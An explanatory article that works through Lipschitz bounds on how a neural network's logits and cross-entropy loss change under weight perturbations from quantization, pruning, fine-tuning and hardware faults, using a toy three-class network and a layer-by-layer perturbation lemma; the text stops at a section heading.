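# Lipschitz bounds on loss change under weight perturbation: how the argument works and where it breaks down

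## Weight perturbations, outputs, losses and Lipschitz constants

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, but they usually change again afterward. For example, an engineer may round them to save memory, or a company may train the model further for a new job. A *weight perturbation* is any such change, written as a vector δ added to the trained weights θ, so that the network runs on θ + δ. The question is how much worse the network can get when δ is small.

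A Lipschitz bound guarantees that the harm is at most some constant times the size of δ, whatever caused the change. But different causes produce δs of very different sizes and shapes, so it helps to know what kinds the bound has to cover.

### Where weight changes come from

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, produces the most controlled changes. Its simplest form, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest value on an evenly spaced grid. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) analyses a grid that runs from −w_max to w_max, where w_max is the largest absolute weight in the matrix. With b bits the spacing is 2·w_max/(2ᵇ − 1), and no weight moves by more than half the spacing, which is w_max/255 at 8 bits and w_max/15 at 4 bits. However, nearly every weight moves, and a single outlier widens the spacing for all the others, so practical schemes usually compute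 w_max over small groups of weights.

Magnitude pruning sets every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so each pruned weight changes by its own magnitude. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies it to small language models at levels from 20% to 60%. Low-rank compression keeps the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly and discards the rest. The resulting δ can change every entry of the matrix, but it contains only the weakest directions.

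Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes a model's weights by widely varying amounts. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured released language models and found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, typically moved the weights by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ of their total norm. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers moved them by about 0.15 of the norm, and long stretches of pretraining by more than a third. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that fine-tuning updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

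Hardware faults are different, because a fault may change only one weight in a billion but change it enormously. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works through the cases for bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Flipping one of the bits that hold a number's leading digits changes it by at most half its value. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which makes any bound proportional to the size of δ useless. Some chips also have permanent "stuck-at" faults, which *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes as fixing a weight at zero or one.

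An attacker can also choose δ to do damage. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), flipping a median of at most 18 bits reduced each of four convolutional networks, a design common in image and sound recognition, to random guessing. An attacker might instead want to change the answer on one input and nothing else. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions on the layers above, the smallest change to one layer that does this has rank one, meaning that all of it lies along a single direction.

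### A network with three classes

A network layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the nonlinear function and produces raw scores called *logits*, one per class, or one per vocabulary token in a language model. From here on, "output" means logits.

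A small example can define the other terms. Let the input be x = (1, 1). The first weight matrix, W₁, has rows (4, 0) and (0, −3), so it maps x to (4, −3), which ReLU turns into (4, 0). The last matrix, W₂, has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), so the logits are (4, 0, 0). Suppose the first class is correct.

*Softmax* turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Here e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e⁰ = 1, so the correct class gets 54.6/56.6 ≈ 0.965 and the other two get about 0.018 each. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.965 ≈ 0.036. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. The *margin* is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 4. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

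Suppose we perturb the last layer by lowering the top-left entry of W₂ from 1 to 0.75 and raising the entry beneath it from 0 to 0.25. The logits become (3, 1, 0), the loss rises to about 0.170 and the margin falls to 2, but the prediction is still right. If both changes are twice as large, the first two logits tie at 2 and the loss is about 0.76. If they are any larger, the model predicts the second class. The loss rises smoothly through the tie while the prediction changes abruptly, so the two need separate treatment even though both depend on the same logits.

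### Lipschitz constants

A function f is Lipschitz, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if some number L satisfies

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

for every pair of points u and v. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest L that works is the function's *Lipschitz constant*.

For a function of one variable, this means that no straight line joining two points on the graph is steeper than L. If the function is smooth, the slope of any such line equals the derivative at some point between the two, by the mean value theorem, so the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere on the curve. For sin t it is 1. For t² there isn't one, because the parabola keeps getting steeper, but if t stays between −3 and 3, the slope is at most 6 in absolute value and the constant is 6. A constant is called *global* if it holds everywhere and *local* if it holds only in a stated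 region.

For a function of several variables, the gradient replaces the slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that on a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length. For a function with several outputs, the constant is the largest factor by which the *Jacobian*, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, can stretch a vector anywhere in the region. ReLU has a corner at zero, but its constant is still 1 because its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

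Any number above a function's Lipschitz constant also gives a valid but weaker bound, and it is easy to mistake such a number for the constant itself. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has appeared in the literature with a constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is ¼.

What makes these constants useful for networks is that they multiply when functions feed into one another. Suppose f has constant L_f, g has constant L_g, and g acts on the output of f. Apply the definition to g, then to f:

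‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖u − v‖

The composite function's constant is therefore at most L_g · L_f, but it can be much smaller. For example, f(t) = ReLU(t) and g(t) = ReLU(−t) each have constant 1, so the product is 1. But f never returns a negative number and g maps every nonnegative number to zero, so g(f(t)) is zero for every t and its true constant is 0. The true constant can equal the product only if the steepest part of f feeds the steepest part of g, which is not guaranteed.

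### Two ways to measure a matrix

The *spectral norm* of a matrix, ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The *Frobenius norm*, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The toy network's W₁, with rows (4, 0) and (0, −3), stretches the vector (1, 0) by a factor of 4, (0, 1) by a factor of 3, and vectors in other directions by factors between 3 and 4, so its spectral norm is 4. Its Frobenius norm is √(16 + 9) = 5.

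The stretch factors 4 and 3 are the matrix's *singular values*. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Compressing W₁ to rank one would keep the 4 and drop the 3, giving a weight change of size 3 in both norms.

The argument uses both norms because they measure different things. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is exactly the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by W, so it describes how much a layer's weights can amplify a disturbance passing through them. The Frobenius norm is a more natural measure of the size of a weight change. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) join all the weight matrices into one vector and take its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum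 of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. Below, ‖δ‖ is this length for the weight change δ across all layers. If only one layer changes, by ΔW, then ‖δ‖ = ‖ΔW‖_F.

Two weight changes with the same Frobenius norm can stretch vectors by very different amounts. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0) has Frobenius norm 5, like W₁, but its spectral norm is also 5 because it acts along only one direction. Real fine-tuning updates tend to be concentrated in a similar way. Altaf compared the updates from instruction training of a small Qwen model with random matrices of the same shape, using the *stable rank*, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The updates' stable rank was 4.5 times lower on average, so at equal Frobenius norm their largest stretch is roughly twice that of random noise.

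### Perturbing the input and perturbing the weights

Most writing on Lipschitz constants in deep learning concerns inputs. The survey by Luo and colleagues defines the whole subject as sensitivity to input perturbations, and much of the interest comes from adversarial examples, small alterations to an image that make a classifier err. Weight perturbations call for a different constant. Soleymani and colleagues set the two side by side. Write f(x; θ) for the logits on input x with weights θ:

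- The *input Lipschitz constant* is the largest value of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over pairs of inputs, with the weights fixed.
- The *parameter Lipschitz constant*, L_θ, is the largest value of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)‖ / ‖θ − θ′‖ over pairs of weight settings, with the input fixed.

A network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input can be very different from its Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights, even when it has only one weight and one input. Let y = w·x. As a function of x it has slope w, and as a function of w it has slope x. If w = 0.1 and x = 50, changing the input by 1 changes the output by 0.1, while changing the weight by 1 changes the output by 50. A guarantee that this network is robust to input changes therefore doesn't limit the error from rounding w.

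So L_θ depends on the input. In the toy classifier, the last layer receives (4, 0), which has length 4, so if only that layer changes, L_θ is 4 regardless of W₂. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (10, 10) raises L_θ to 40. The Lipschitz constant with respect to the input stays the same because it is defined over all inputs.

L_θ usually has to be specified for a region of weights as well. Two one-weight layers in a row output w₂·w₁·x. With x = 1 and both weights equal to t, the output is the parabola t² again, which has no global Lipschitz constant. So for networks with more than one layer, L_θ generally means a local constant, valid for weights within some stated distance of the trained ones.

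### The two-step argument

All the pieces of the standard argument are now in place. The weights determine the logits, and the logits determine the loss, so the loss is a composition of two functions and their constants multiply. Write ℓ(θ) for the loss on one example and L_ℓ for the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the logits:

**|ℓ(θ + δ) − ℓ(θ)| ≤ L_ℓ · ‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ L_ℓ · L_θ · ‖δ‖**

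The loss cannot change much unless the output does, and the output cannot change much unless the weights do. For cross-entropy, L_ℓ is √2. L_θ is much harder to determine because it grows with the size of the input and with the weights of the other layers.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, so although a small δ guarantees a small change in the loss, a large δ need not increase the loss. In the toy network, the second hidden unit is off at x = (1, 1), so adding a million to every entry in the second column of W₂ would leave the logits at (4, 0, 0).

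The earlier perturbation gives a first idea of how tight the chain is. It moved two weights by 0.25 each, so ‖δ‖ ≈ 0.354. The logits went from (4, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0), a distance of about 1.414, and the loss rose by about 0.134. With L_θ = 4 and L_ℓ = √2, the chain allows a rise of up to 2, about fifteen times the actual rise. All the slack comes from the loss step, because the logits moved by exactly four times the weight change, the maximum L_θ allows.

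## From a change in the output to a change in the loss

All the slack in the toy example came from the second step of the chain, from the logits to the loss. That step depends only on the loss function, so we can calculate its constant exactly.

### Where √2 comes from

Write z for the logits, y for the correct class and p_k for the probability that softmax assigns to class k. With C classes, the cross-entropy loss −ln p_y is

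ℓ(z) = −z_y + ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is e^(z_k) divided by the total, which is p_k. The −z_y term subtracts 1 from the derivative for the correct class. So the gradient is softmax(z) − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. At the toy network's logits, (4, 0, 0), the gradient is about (−0.035, 0.018, 0.018).

Softmax(z) and e_y are both lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and two such lists are never more than √2 apart. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove the constant this way in a line. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, work through the entries one at a time, which takes longer but gives more. The squared length of the gradient is (1 − p_y)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong classes. Those probabilities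 add up to 1 − p_y, and the squares of nonnegative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. So the second part is also at most (1 − p_y)², and

**‖softmax(z) − e_y‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y) ≤ √2**

A function whose gradient is never longer than √2 is √2-Lipschitz. No smaller constant works for all logits, because the gradient's length approaches √2 as the probability of one wrong class approaches 1. Some papers give looser constants. For example, Roulet and Harchaoui (2020) give 2 in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks*.

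The middle expression, √2(1 − p_y), explains most of the slack in the toy example. At (4, 0, 0) the correct class has probability 0.965, so the slope there is at most 0.05, rather than 1.41. This limit grows as p_y falls, so a bound for the whole move has to use its largest value along the way. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so along a straight line both the loss and 1 − p_y are largest at one of the ends. Moving to (3, 1, 0) raises 1 − p_y from 0.035 to 0.156. The move has length √2, so the loss can rise by at most √2 × 0.156 × √2 ≈ 0.31.

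That calculation uses the new logits. If we know only that the logits move by at most r, we can use the log-odds of the correct class, u = ln(p_y/(1 − p_y)). The loss equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and u is √2-Lipschitz in the logits, so the new loss is at most ln(1 + e^(√2·r − u)). In the toy network, u is about 3.31 and r is √2, so the loss rises by at most about 0.20. This is a tenth of the bound given by the global constant, and computing it requires only r and the original prediction.

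### Datasets and language models

The average loss over a dataset can't change by more than the average size of the individual changes, so it changes by at most √2 times the average distance that the logits move. Metel and Takeda (2022), in *Perturbed Iterate SGD for Lipschitz Continuous Loss Functions*, apply the same rule to the loss as a function of the weights. If each example's loss has its own Lipschitz constant, the average of those constants is a Lipschitz constant for the average loss. Averaging helps because L_θ depends on the input, and a few very large inputs don't have to determine the constant for the whole dataset. Metel and Takeda tested this on a small digit classifier, averaging the constants of 18,624 images.

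An average constant gives little information about a rare input on which the output changes by a large amount. Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, handle such inputs by clipping. If the new model's output is more than c away from a reference model's output on the same input, they pull it back to within c. With cross-entropy on the logits, this would limit the change in loss on every example to √2·c, however far the weights had moved. Clipping requires running both models.

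For a classifier with a single weight matrix, Toure and Stephens combine the two steps into a complete bound. If compression discards some of the matrix's singular values and no input is longer than R, the average loss changes by at most L_ℓ · R times the square root of the sum of the discarded values' squares. In the toy network, for example, the last layer has singular values √2 and 1, and its input is (4, 0). Compressing the layer to rank one discards the smaller value, 1. Its direction is the only one that contributes to the first logit, and it produced the entire output for this input, so the logits become (0, 0, 0). The loss rises by 1.06, within the bound of 5.66.

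A language model's loss on a text is the next-token cross-entropy averaged over positions. Each vocabulary entry is a class, and the Lipschitz constant is still √2 for any vocabulary size. Researchers often report *perplexity*, the exponential of this average. If the logits move by 0.1 per position on average, perplexity changes by a factor of at most e^0.141, or about 1.15. This bound holds only when both models are given the same text, because once they generate different tokens, their later inputs differ.

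The bound based on Euclidean distance is loose when there are many logits. If each of 100,000 logits moves by 0.01, the distance is about 3.2 and the bound allows a loss change of 4.5. Gonon and colleagues prove their result for a family of norms. In one version, the loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any single logit, so the bound here is 0.02.

### Which losses qualify

Several other common losses have Lipschitz constants too, but some do not.

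| Loss | Function of | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | logits | √2 |
| Binary cross-entropy | one logit | 1 |
| Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·z) with y = ±1 | one score z | 1 |
| Absolute error | one number | 1 |
| Squared error, ½‖z − t‖² | output z, target t | none in general; 2B if z and t have length at most B |
| Log loss, −ln p_y | probabilities | none |
| 0–1 error | logits | none |

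Squared error has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all outputs, because it gets steeper as the output moves away from the target. If the target is 0, moving the output from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.105 to the loss, while moving it from 100 to 100.1 adds about 10. Toure and Stephens point out that networks often have bounded outputs in practice, for example because the last layer ends in a function such as tanh. Without such a function, the argument becomes circular when the weights change, because the limit B must also cover the perturbed network's outputs. We therefore need a bound on the output before we have a constant for the loss.

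Log loss on probabilities is the same quantity as cross-entropy on logits, but it has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope, −1/p, grows without bound in magnitude as p approaches zero. If the correct class's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a change of about 0.01, the loss rises by 4.6. With two classes, the same change requires the logits to move by at least 3.26, so the √2 bound allows a rise of 4.61, almost exactly the true one. "Output" therefore has to mean logits in the two-step argument, since a guarantee that the probabilities are stable to two decimal places doesn't limit the loss.

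The 0–1 error is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. As Gonon and colleagues note, two outputs can be arbitrarily close and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so this error has no finite Lipschitz constant. They replace it with a loss that is 0 when the margin exceeds some γ, 1 when the margin is negative, and linear in between. They give its Lipschitz constant as 2/γ, though √2/γ also works because the margin is √2-Lipschitz. A smaller γ brings the loss closer to the 0–1 error but makes the constant larger.

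### A stable loss does not mean a stable output

The inequality implies that a small change in the logits produces only a small change in the loss, but a large change in the logits can also leave the loss unchanged.

The simplest way to change the output without changing the loss is to add the same number to every logit. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when softmax normalizes, so the probabilities don't change. Adding 10 to each of the toy network's logits moves the output by 10√3 ≈ 17.3 and the loss by exactly 0, although the bound on the loss change is 24.5. Subtracting the average change from every logit before measuring the distance removes this kind of slack.

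Other changes to the output alter the probabilities but not the loss. Going from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 0, 1) swaps the probabilities of the two wrong classes, which doesn't change the loss because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. For example, if the next word in a language model's test text is "blue", moving probability from "grey" to "seven" has no effect on the loss at that position, but it makes the model more likely to write "seven" there when it samples its own text.

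The loss also saturates once the correct class has nearly all the probability, because it is already close to zero and can't fall much further. At an output of (4, 0, 0), the loss is about 0.036. Moving to (14, 0, 0) changes the output by 10 but removes only that 0.036, to within rounding.

The bound is nearly exact for the earlier step when the model is confidently wrong. That step lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1. Starting from (0, 8, 0), it raises the loss from about 8 to about 10, an increase of 1.9995 compared with the bound of 2. The same step from (4, 0, 0) raised the loss by 0.13, and the reverse step from (4, 0, 0) lowers it by only 0.027.

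### Averages hide opposite changes

The average loss can barely change even if the loss on every example moves. Suppose rounding the weights adds Gaussian noise to the logits, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently for each logit and each example. To a first approximation, each example's loss changes by the gradient times the noise. These changes are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel over many examples. The curvature of the loss still raises the average, because cross-entropy is convex, but by at most σ²/2. With σ = 0.1, the loss on an example that the model gets badly wrong typically moves up or down by about 0.14, while the average over a large dataset rises by no more than 0.005.

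Real rounding errors are not pure noise. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work on GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, in which 4-bit rounding lowered models' confidence in the true label. A consistent drop like that doesn't cancel out, but quantization can also lower the loss. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by whether the model OPT-30B answered them correctly before and after quantization. The perplexity of the right answers fell slightly in every group except the questions that went from right to wrong.

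The matrix that minimises the average loss doesn't necessarily minimise the loss on each example, because training accepts a higher loss on some examples to lower it on others. A perturbation can therefore lower the loss on some examples. In one step of a proof, Toure and Stephens assume that the matrix minimises the loss on every example, but their bound still holds because it limits both increases and decreases in loss.

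Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in accuracy. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines a *flip rate* as the share of answers that go from right to wrong plus the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the second share minus the first. If 3% of answers go each way, accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 6%.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured changes in decisions and accuracy for two models, Clef and Clef-flash, over roughly 31,000 decisions. Quantizing the 27-billion-parameter Clef to 4 bits changed 1,000 decisions, and quantizing Clef-flash to 8 bits changed 183, with no measurable change in accuracy in either case. Switching inference software alone changed about 155 decisions for Clef and 67 to 75 for Clef-flash. Most of Clef's 1,000 changes therefore probably come from rounding, but a sizable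 share of Clef-flash's 183 may not.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balanced well. This is surprising because models usually have more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, and a wrong answer has to change to the one correct option to count as an improvement. The paper explains the balance with two observations. Wrong answers changed much more often than right ones, because the gap between a model's first and second choices was smaller on average when it was wrong. When wrong answers changed, they also became correct slightly more often than chance would predict.

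The Lipschitz bound is more informative here than an unchanged average loss because it limits the average *absolute* change in loss, in which rises and falls can't cancel. If the logits move by 0.01 on average, the average absolute change in loss is at most 0.014.

### Small loss changes near a tie

The prediction on a single example can change even when the loss barely does. Consider logits of (2.01, 2, 0), with the first class correct. Swapping the first two logits moves the output by 0.014 and raises the loss by only 0.01, but makes the prediction wrong. The step from (4, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0) raised the loss thirteen times as much without changing the prediction.

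The loss can fall even as the prediction becomes wrong. Suppose the first class is correct and the probabilities change from (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) to (0.36, 0.40, 0.24). The loss falls from 1.05 to 1.02 because the correct class gains probability, but the model now predicts the second class.

If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. Above ln C, the correct class has less than 1/C of the probability, so some other class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. With two classes, the two thresholds are equal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 11.5, which includes many ordinary predictions.

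Quantization seems to do much of its damage in this uncertain region. *One Model, Two Precisions* describes work on GPTQ which found that confidence fell disproportionately on examples where the original model already had low confidence. Whether quantization changes a prediction therefore depends on the prediction's margin, and is hard to judge from the size of the loss change.

### When the loss follows the output

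For a small change Δz in the logits, the change in the loss is approximately

Δℓ ≈ ‖softmax(z) − e_y‖ · ‖Δz‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradient and Δz. The Lipschitz bound replaces the first factor with √2 and the cosine with 1. The loss follows the output closely only when both replacements are nearly accurate. That requires a model that gives the correct class little probability, and a change that moves the correct logit against the rival that holds most of the rest. At (4, 0, 0) the cosine was already 0.87, so the slack was almost entirely due to the small gradient.

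With many classes the angle can matter far more. Random noise in 100,000 logits is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01, the output moves by about 3.2 and the bound allows a loss change of 4.5, but the typical change is at most 0.014. A change that consistently raises one wrong token's logit relative to the correct token's can increase the loss by 0.014 while moving the output by only 0.01. The distance between two sets of logits therefore gives a reliable upper bound on the loss increase, but a poor estimate of it unless the direction is also known.

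## How layers turn a weight change into an output change

The constant for the loss step is √2 for every network, but the other constant in the chain, L_θ, depends on the network because an error that starts in one layer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the logits. To find L_θ, we follow the error through those layers.

Take a network with d layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_d. Let h₀ be the input x and hᵢ the list of numbers, or *activations*, that layer i passes on after ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU and produces the logits. Uᵢ is the change to Wᵢ. In this section, bars around a matrix mean the spectral norm. The formulas leave out biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs, because a bias works like a weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

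### A change in one layer

Suppose only layer k changes. Its input stays the same, so its output changes by exactly Uₖhₖ₋₁, the weight change times the incoming activation. This error has length at most ‖Uₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) shows that no smaller bound holds for every activation of a given length. If layer k is the last one, the error is added directly to the logits.

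Otherwise it goes through ReLU, which never moves two vectors further apart, and then through the next matrix, which stretches it by at most that matrix's spectral norm. Repeating this up to the logits gives

**‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ ‖W_d‖ · … · ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ · ‖Uₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖**

The toy network shows how much the accuracy of this bound can vary. With x = (1, 1), adding 0.1 to both entries in the top row of W₁ raises the first hidden unit from 4 to 4.2, and the first logit rises by the same amount. The output therefore changes by 0.2, while the bound is 0.283, because W₂ can stretch a vector by up to √2 but doesn't stretch this one. The same change to the bottom row moves the second hidden unit from −3 to −2.8, but ReLU still returns zero, so the output doesn't change. With x = (1, −1), both hidden units are active. Adding 0.1 and −0.1 to the bottom row then moves the logits from (4, 3, 3) to (4,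 3.2, 3.2), a distance of 0.283, which equals the bound.

If we don't know the activations, we can bound them too. When no input is longer than B, the activations arriving at layer k are no longer than B times the product of the earlier layers' norms. Write M for B · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖, the largest output that the norms allow. The bound for one changed layer becomes

M · ‖Uₖ‖ / ‖Wₖ‖

So a weight change whose spectral norm is 1% of its layer's spectral norm can move the output by at most 1% of M, whichever layer it is in. For a weight change of fixed absolute size, the bound is largest in the layer with the smallest spectral norm.

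### Changes in several layers

Rounding changes every layer, so each layer receives activations that already contain an error. Write h̃ᵢ for the perturbed activations and Δᵢ for the distance between the perturbed and original outputs of layer i, measured before ReLU. Layer i now multiplies h̃ᵢ₋₁ by Wᵢ + Uᵢ, and its output moves by

(Wᵢ + Uᵢ)h̃ᵢ₋₁ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ = (Wᵢ + Uᵢ)(h̃ᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁) + Uᵢhᵢ₋₁

Taking lengths gives a recursion that starts from Δ₀ = 0:

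**Δᵢ ≤ (‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖) · Δᵢ₋₁ + ‖Uᵢ‖ · ‖hᵢ₋₁‖**

The right side has three terms. The first, ‖Wᵢ‖ · Δᵢ₋₁, is the *inherited error*, scaled by the original weights. The second, ‖Uᵢ‖ · ‖hᵢ₋₁‖, is the *new error*, the same quantity as in the one-layer case. The third, ‖Uᵢ‖ · Δᵢ₋₁, is the *interaction* between the inherited error and the new weight change. It is a product of two small numbers, so it usually matters little in any one layer, but it can add up over many.

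The recursion has a simple solution. Write εᵢ for the relative change ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖, and measure each error as a fraction rᵢ of the largest output that layer i could have. Then rᵢ ≤ (1 + εᵢ) · rᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, which is the same as 1 + rᵢ ≤ (1 + εᵢ)(1 + rᵢ₋₁). After all d layers,

**‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ M · [(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) … (1 + ε_d) − 1]**

This holds for weight changes of any size.

### The perturbation lemma

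The best-known version of this bound comes from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. PAC-Bayesian methods limit a model's error on new data partly by asking how much random noise its weights can tolerate, so the proof needed a limit on how far noise moves the output. Their lemma covers ReLU networks with d layers and inputs no longer than B. If every layer satisfies

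‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖ / d

then

**‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)**

where e ≈ 2.718. In the shorter notation, this is e · M times the sum of the relative changes.

The factor e comes from the interaction. The condition lets Neyshabur and colleagues replace ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖ in the recursion with (1 + 1/d) · ‖Wᵢ‖. An error from the first layer passes through d − 1 later layers, so the interactions multiply it by at most (1 + 1/d)^(d−1), which is below e for any depth. Errors from later layers pass through fewer layers, so the interactions multiply them by less, but the lemma uses e for every layer to keep the formula short.

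The formula can fail without the condition. In a network of ten layers, each with a single weight of 1, doubling every weight raises the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1,024, but the formula bounds the change at only 10e ≈ 27. The condition limits changes to 10% per layer in this network, and to 1% per layer in a network with a hundred layers.

### Ten layers and a 1% change

Suppose a network has ten layers of equal spectral norm, the input has length 1, and each layer changes by 1% of its norm. The relative changes add up to 0.1, so the lemma's bound is 0.1 · e · M, or about 0.27 · M.

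| Spectral norm of each layer | Largest possible output, M | Bound from the lemma | Bound from the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 57.7 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 278 | 107 |

The bound grows a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but in every row it is 27% of the largest output that the norms allow. The recursion gives 10.5%, since 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105, so the lemma's simplification loosens the bound by a factor of about 2.6. This is small compared with the gap between M and the outputs of a real network.

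Random weights show how large this gap can be. A common initialisation for ReLU networks draws each weight at random with variance 2 divided by the layer's width, which keeps the length of the activations roughly constant. The spectral norm of a wide square layer is then about 2.83. With ten such layers and an input of length 1, the output has length about 1.4, but M is about 33,000. For a 1% change in each layer, the lemma's bound on the output change is about 8,900.

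Measuring the activations instead of bounding them removes part of the slack. In the same random network, the input to the last layer has length about 1, so a 1% change to that layer's weights moves the output by at most 0.028. But if only the first layer changes, the bound is still about 330, because it includes the product of the nine later layers' norms. The remaining slack comes from assuming that each of those layers stretches the error as much as it can.

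*Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (2026) gives one reason why norm bounds are loose near initialisation. Bounding a layer's features by the norms of its initial weights implicitly assumes that those weights are fully correlated with the layer's input activations. The paper instead compares the real activations with a nearby version independent of the layer's initial weights, and uses norms only to bound the small difference.

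Bounds on input changes are loose in the same way. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that a global bound grows exponentially with depth, while the network's gradients near a given input may be much smaller. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains that the exact input Lipschitz constant within such a region is the size of the gradient. For the toy network near (1, 1), this constant is 4, while the product of the layers' norms is 5.66.

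### When errors really compound

The output change can actually grow with depth as fast as the recursion's bound. Suppose a chain has 50 layers, each with a single weight of 1, and receives an input of 1. Raising every weight by 1% raises the output from 1 to 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. The new errors from each layer add up to 50%, and their interactions add the other 14 percentage points. ReLU has no effect because every number is positive, and the output change equals the bound exactly.

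The errors compound only when they change the output in the same direction. If half of the weights rise by 1% and the other half fall by 1%, the chain's output drops by only 0.25%.

With matrices, pushing the same way becomes a condition on directions. Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches most, and an output direction in which the result points. These are its top *singular directions*. For the error to reach the bound:

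- The input must have length B and lie along the direction that W₁ stretches most.
- Each layer's top output direction must be the next layer's top input direction.
- ReLU must leave the activations unchanged, so they can't have negative entries before it.
- Each Uᵢ must act along the same pair of directions as Wᵢ, with the same sign.

The chain of single weights meets the conditions on direction automatically, because it has only one direction to offer.

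Evans and Tanner used a ten-layer linear network with 32 units per hidden layer to test a related bound, which gives a minimum size for any weight change that alters the output in a chosen way. No change they found was smaller than this minimum, and the minimum varied from layer to layer at close to the same rate as the sizes actually needed. The changes didn't reach the bound exactly, which they attribute to the input and target output not aligning perfectly with the dominant singular directions.

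If all the weights of a d-layer ReLU network without biases are multiplied by 1.01, its output grows by a factor of exactly 1.01ᵈ, however its layers line up. A 50-layer network's logits therefore grow by 64% on every input. The relative growth is the same as in the recursion, but it applies to the actual output instead of M. This particular change can't alter a prediction, since all the logits grow by the same factor.

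### When later layers damp the error

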